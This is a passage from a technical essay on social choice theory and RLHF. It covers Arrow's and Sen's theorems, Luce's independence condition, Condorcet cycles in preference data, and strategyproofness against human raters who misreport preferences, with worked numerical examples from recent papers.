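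Training has no dictator in Arrow's sense, because no rater's preferences prevail on every prompt and in every profile. Mishra points out that this condition is weak, since a rule that gave all the power to two raters would satisfy it. A single rater can still decide the result on a prompt that nobody else labelled.

Unanimity holds when scores are unrestricted but can fail when they depend on shared parameters. A linear reward model can therefore violate both independence and unanimity. Arrow's theorem implies only that a rule must violate at least one of its conditions, so it doesn't explain why both of these can fail.

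Developers can choose which condition to give up by choosing the loss function. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces losses for gradient descent that approximate the Copeland and Kemeny rules. It describes a trade-off between satisfying the axioms and keeping the optimisation stable.

### Luce's condition has the same name

Papers on RLHF also use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a condition that comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Luce's condition concerns one person's choice probabilities. Under it, someone who picks y twice as often as z from one list will do so from any list that contains both. Arrow's condition concerns how a rule combines many people's rankings. The logistic model of choice used in ordinary training assumes Luce's condition, but the resulting rule violates Arrow's.

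Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, explain why Luce's condition fails for text. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they split evenly between the words "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" divides the cat lovers between two words for the same animal, so "dog" gets 50% and "cat" and "feline" get 25% each. The ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2.

This does little harm when raters compare two responses at a time, but it can reverse the result when they choose from a longer list. Suppose 60% of raters want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and each list contains two answers of the more popular kind and one of the other. If the majority splits evenly, its two answers get 30% each and the minority's answer gets 40%. A logistic model fitted to these choices gives the minority's answer the higher score, by log(4/3), or about 0.29. With one answer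 of each kind, the majority's answer would lead by log(3/2), or about 0.41.

Xu and colleagues work out when the reversal happens. Let p be the share of people who want the popular kind, q the share of sampled answers that are of that kind, and s the number of answers on each list. With enough data, a fully optimised policy produces only the unpopular kind if s is at least 3 and

$$p<\frac{q-q^s}{1-q^s-(1-q)^s}.$$

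When each list has two answers (s = 2), the right side is one half, so the majority's preference prevails. When each list has four and q = 0.8, it is about 0.66, so a 60% majority loses. Popular answers split the vote more as the model gets better at producing them.

One experiment tested this on the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with GPT-4 simulating the raters. It chose a response written by GPT-4 over one written by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs learned this preference. A reward model trained on lists of three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response predicted choices less accurately than a coin toss, because the three GPT-4 responses had split the 70%, leaving each with about 23% against 30% for the GPT-3.5 response. The experiment used only one prompt and simulated raters, but the arithmetic would be the same with people.

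Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking raters to pick the best of three options, but this helps only if the developer analyses the answers with a model that allows for different types of rater.

### Raters with structured preferences

Arrow's proof needs raters who might hold any ranking. If real preferences have more structure, some rule might meet all the other conditions.

Arrow's impossibility sometimes disappears when raters' preferences have enough structure. Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and brevity, and each rater's utility is a positively weighted sum of the two. If the raters are ordered by how much weight they give accuracy relative to brevity, then for any two responses, either everyone agrees or the preference switches at one point in the order. With an odd number of raters, the majority on every pair therefore includes the middle rater, so the majority ranking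 is the same as that rater's. Majority voting then satisfies unanimity and independence and never cycles. The middle rater is not a dictator, because who is in the middle depends on everyone's preferences.

A third feature rules out this way of avoiding Arrow's theorem. If one response is only accurate, one is only brief and one is only friendly, raters who put different positive weights on these qualities can rank the three in all six possible orders. Under a rule that satisfies independence, other responses cannot affect how these three are ranked, so Arrow's theorem applies to the three alone. If the rule also meets the other conditions, one rater must dictate their order.

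Two features are enough for Arrow's theorem to apply if some raters dislike a feature that others like, because any three responses that don't lie on a straight line in the feature space can then appear in all six orders. Requiring the collective ranking to be linear as well only reduces the number of available rules, so it doesn't avoid the theorem. The theorem therefore applies to linear social choice with realistic embeddings, which have hundreds of features.

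In 1979 the economists Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite reached a similar result for choices between bundles of public goods. They showed that Arrow's conclusion still holds when everyone wants more of every good and preferences are continuous and convex. Convexity roughly means that people like balanced bundles.

### Why scores do not make people comparable

Arrow's rankings record no strength of preference, while a reward model produces numbers. One might therefore expect numerical rewards to avoid his theorem.

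In 1977, Kalai and David Schmeidler studied a model in which people have numerical utilities, but the zero and the unit of each person's scale are arbitrary. They proved that a rule satisfying unanimity, a suitable form of independence and a continuity condition must still follow one person's preferences.

Suppose one person gives two responses utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 1. Both people could equally report 1 and 0 by moving the zero and changing the unit. The utilities for a single pair therefore show only which response each person prefers. The strength of that preference could be measured relative to a third response, but using that measurement to rank the first two would violate independence.

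Escaping the theorem requires measuring everyone's preferences on a common scale. Even a separate reward model for each rater wouldn't provide one, because the unit of a Bradley-Terry score comes from the noise in the labels. If one rater had ten times as much at stake as another but judged ten times as noisily, both would produce the same labels and the same scores. Adding up these scores gives extra weight to consistent raters, who may or may not care the most.

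The escape works if everyone's choices are equally noisy, and noisy enough that the logistic curve is nearly straight, because win rates then closely track average utility. Average utility never cycles, and comparing two responses requires only people's utilities for those two. The distortion guarantees also assume equal noise, and we can't check that assumption using pairwise labels that lack rater identifiers.

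*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up users' utilities by appealing to widely accepted axioms, but notes that the supporting theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, while the paper's utilities describe definite outcomes. Even if a theorem of this type applied perfectly, it would not determine the weights. The best-known one, by the economist John Harsanyi, implies that social welfare is a weighted sum of utilities but gives no way to put different people's utilities on the same scale. Doubling one person's utilities can change which response has the highest total.

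### How common Condorcet cycles are

Condorcet cycles make the conflict between Arrow's conditions visible, so their frequency indicates how much it matters in practice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain under some conditions. For at least three raters and n responses,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one Condorcet cycle})\;\ge\;1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

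where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number of raters is fixed and the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as if cycles became certain when the pool of annotators grows, but Liu and colleagues prove nothing of the kind.

In the more general version, adding raters often makes majority cycles less likely. Each response has a positive weight λ, and each rater independently builds a ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. A random rater then prefers y to z with probability λ_y/(λ_y + λ_z). If the weights all differ and the list of responses is fixed, the majority in a large enough group will almost certainly prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, which rules out a cycle.

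The theorem needs only one cycle anywhere in the list. If three raters rank at random, any given three responses have only about a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, but 100 responses contain 161,700 sets of three. A reward model's ranking must contradict at least one majority preference in each cycle, but it could still match most of the others.

The chance of a cycle depends heavily on the assumption that rankings are independent and random. Under that assumption, a rater might rank two paraphrases of the same answer far apart. If raters instead cared only about length, with some wanting more and some less, no number of responses would produce a cycle. Cycles are also impossible in the accuracy and brevity example.

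With three raters in the same model, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and with more raters it falls faster. Without a Condorcet winner, Nash learning spreads its answers over at least three responses, which Liu and colleagues interpret hopefully, as preserving minority preferences. But if the weights differ and there is no winner because there are few raters, the variety reflects who happened to be hired more than any lasting division in the population.

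Measurements on real people are scarce. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare images from four AI models on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Five designers judged each of the 80 prompts on each criterion. Five people who ranked at random would produce a cycle on about 21% of prompts, and the observed rate was at or below this on all nine criteria. No individual designer's choices contained a cycle, but designers kept comparing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some.

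Cycles seem to be common among AI judges. *Close and Sort* (2026) found at least one cycle in 34.69% of 3,600 sets of language-model judgments, with rates from about 22% to 41% across nine groups. When the win rates were reduced to their two main components, only 118 sets had cycles, so many of the cycles may come from noise or fine detail. The finding matters for developers who use AI feedback, but it provides little evidence about people.

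*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trains on several hundred cyclic examples that it built deliberately by switching criteria, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. These examples show that a model can learn cycles, but not how often cycles occur. None of this work measures how often they occur when people compare chatbot responses. The Habermas Machine data could provide a rate for text, since five people in each group ranked the same four statements.

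### Strategic raters

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about strategic voting. Suppose a voting rule accepts any rankings, picks a single winner without using chance, and can elect at least three alternatives. Then either the same voter always gets their favourite, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

In the 55–45 population, the 55 raters want A, but training gives them B. If 36 of them pretend to rank C above B, B's Borda score falls from 0.725 to 0.545, and A wins with 0.55. They exploit the violation of independence, since their false reports concern only B and C but change whether A or B wins.

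Dai and Fleisig consider manipulation less pressing in AI training, because there are very many alternatives and the output is a scoring function instead of a winner. They also cite work on classifiers by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. In the example above, 36 of the 100 raters have to lie to change which response ranks first, which supports their view.

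However, with a scoring function, each false comparison has a small, reliable effect, whereas one false ballot in an election usually changes nothing. A single rater who falsely puts C above B reduces B's lead in the fitted scores by about 0.018 points. If the KL weight is 0.1 and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often, this raises A's share of the trained model's responses from about 0.5% to 0.6%. The gain is tiny, but the rater doesn't need to coordinate with others or know how they will answer.

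Numerical ratings are easier to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three evaluators who rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first can report 0 instead, which lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their honest rating of 3. The median stays at 6. If the developer uses the median and each evaluator wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating, nobody can gain by lying.

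Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate each rater's reward function and maximise the sum. In one of their examples, the first rater values only the first feature of a response and the second rater values only the second. Response a has half a unit of each feature, and response b has three-quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second:

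| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| True utility to the first rater | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Utility to the second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Utility the first rater reports when lying | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater lies | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If the first rater claims to dislike the second feature, the result switches to b and that rater gains a quarter of a unit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

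A method that gives none of its k raters a reason to lie can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average utility. This follows from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater, who may disagree with everyone else, or choose between two fixed responses, which may both be nearly worthless.

Their remedy estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. They assume that a policy can adjust the average level of each feature independently, a structure that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't allow for. Under this assumption, with d features and n labels per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels per rater.

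The method needs to know which rater gave each label, and it may need a great many labels. Its bound on lost utility contains the term k√(d/n). For k = 1,000 raters and d = 768 features, that term falls below 1 only when n, the number of labels per rater, exceeds 768 million, ignoring constants. The bound may be very loose, but it gives no assurance at a realistic scale.

The median can also have the opposite sign from the average. In the earlier example, three voters give a feature weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, so the median is 0.1 and the average is about −0.27. The proposed method would therefore increase a feature that lowers average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues also obtain strategyproof rules by holding a separate vote on each question, which likewise discards information about how much people care.

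All of these results are theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested whether real raters misreport to influence a model. Members of the public who rate answers in a deployed product may have more reason to do so than hired contractors, especially on political topics. One person can also open many accounts. Social choice theorists call resistance to this false-name-proofness, and Conitzer and colleagues note that it matters most for votes held over the internet.

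### Sen's paradox and personalised answers

Sen's theorem concerns choices that are private to one person, such as the colour of their bedroom walls. Suppose at least two people each have the final say over some pair of alternatives that differ only in a private matter of theirs. Sen proved that no rule can respect both these rights and every unanimous preference, whatever preferences people hold.

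Mishra's example for AI doesn't produce this conflict. Two raters disagree about whether a model should call a political party fascist, deny that it is, or stay neutral. If each rater decides between the pair of answers assigned to them, the result is the denial. There is no other answer that both raters prefer to the denial, because they agree only that neutrality is better than the accusation.

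A different example does. A company's writing assistant can give frank criticism to one of two employees or to neither. The first employee dislikes such criticism, but would rather receive it than see a sensitive colleague receive it. The second enjoys it, but thinks the first needs it more:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | Neither | Only the first | Only the second |
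| Second employee | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |

If each employee controls their own settings, the first turns criticism off and the second turns it on. But both would prefer that only the first received criticism.

Sen's theorem assumes that people have private choices, and personalised answers create them, so personalisation doesn't avoid the paradox. When everyone gets the same answer, nobody has a private choice about it, so the theorem doesn't apply unless the options are whole policies, some of which differ only on prompts that one person sends. With personalisation, rights and unanimity conflict only when people have preferences about the answers that others receive. If each user cares only about their own answers, giving everyone their favourite respects both.

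Many people care what others are told, because some answers affect people besides the one who asked. Dai and Fleisig distinguish preferences, which a developer can personalise, from judgments that must apply to all users. Sen's theorem gives no way to sort topics into these two categories, so someone has to do that before anybody's rights can take effect.
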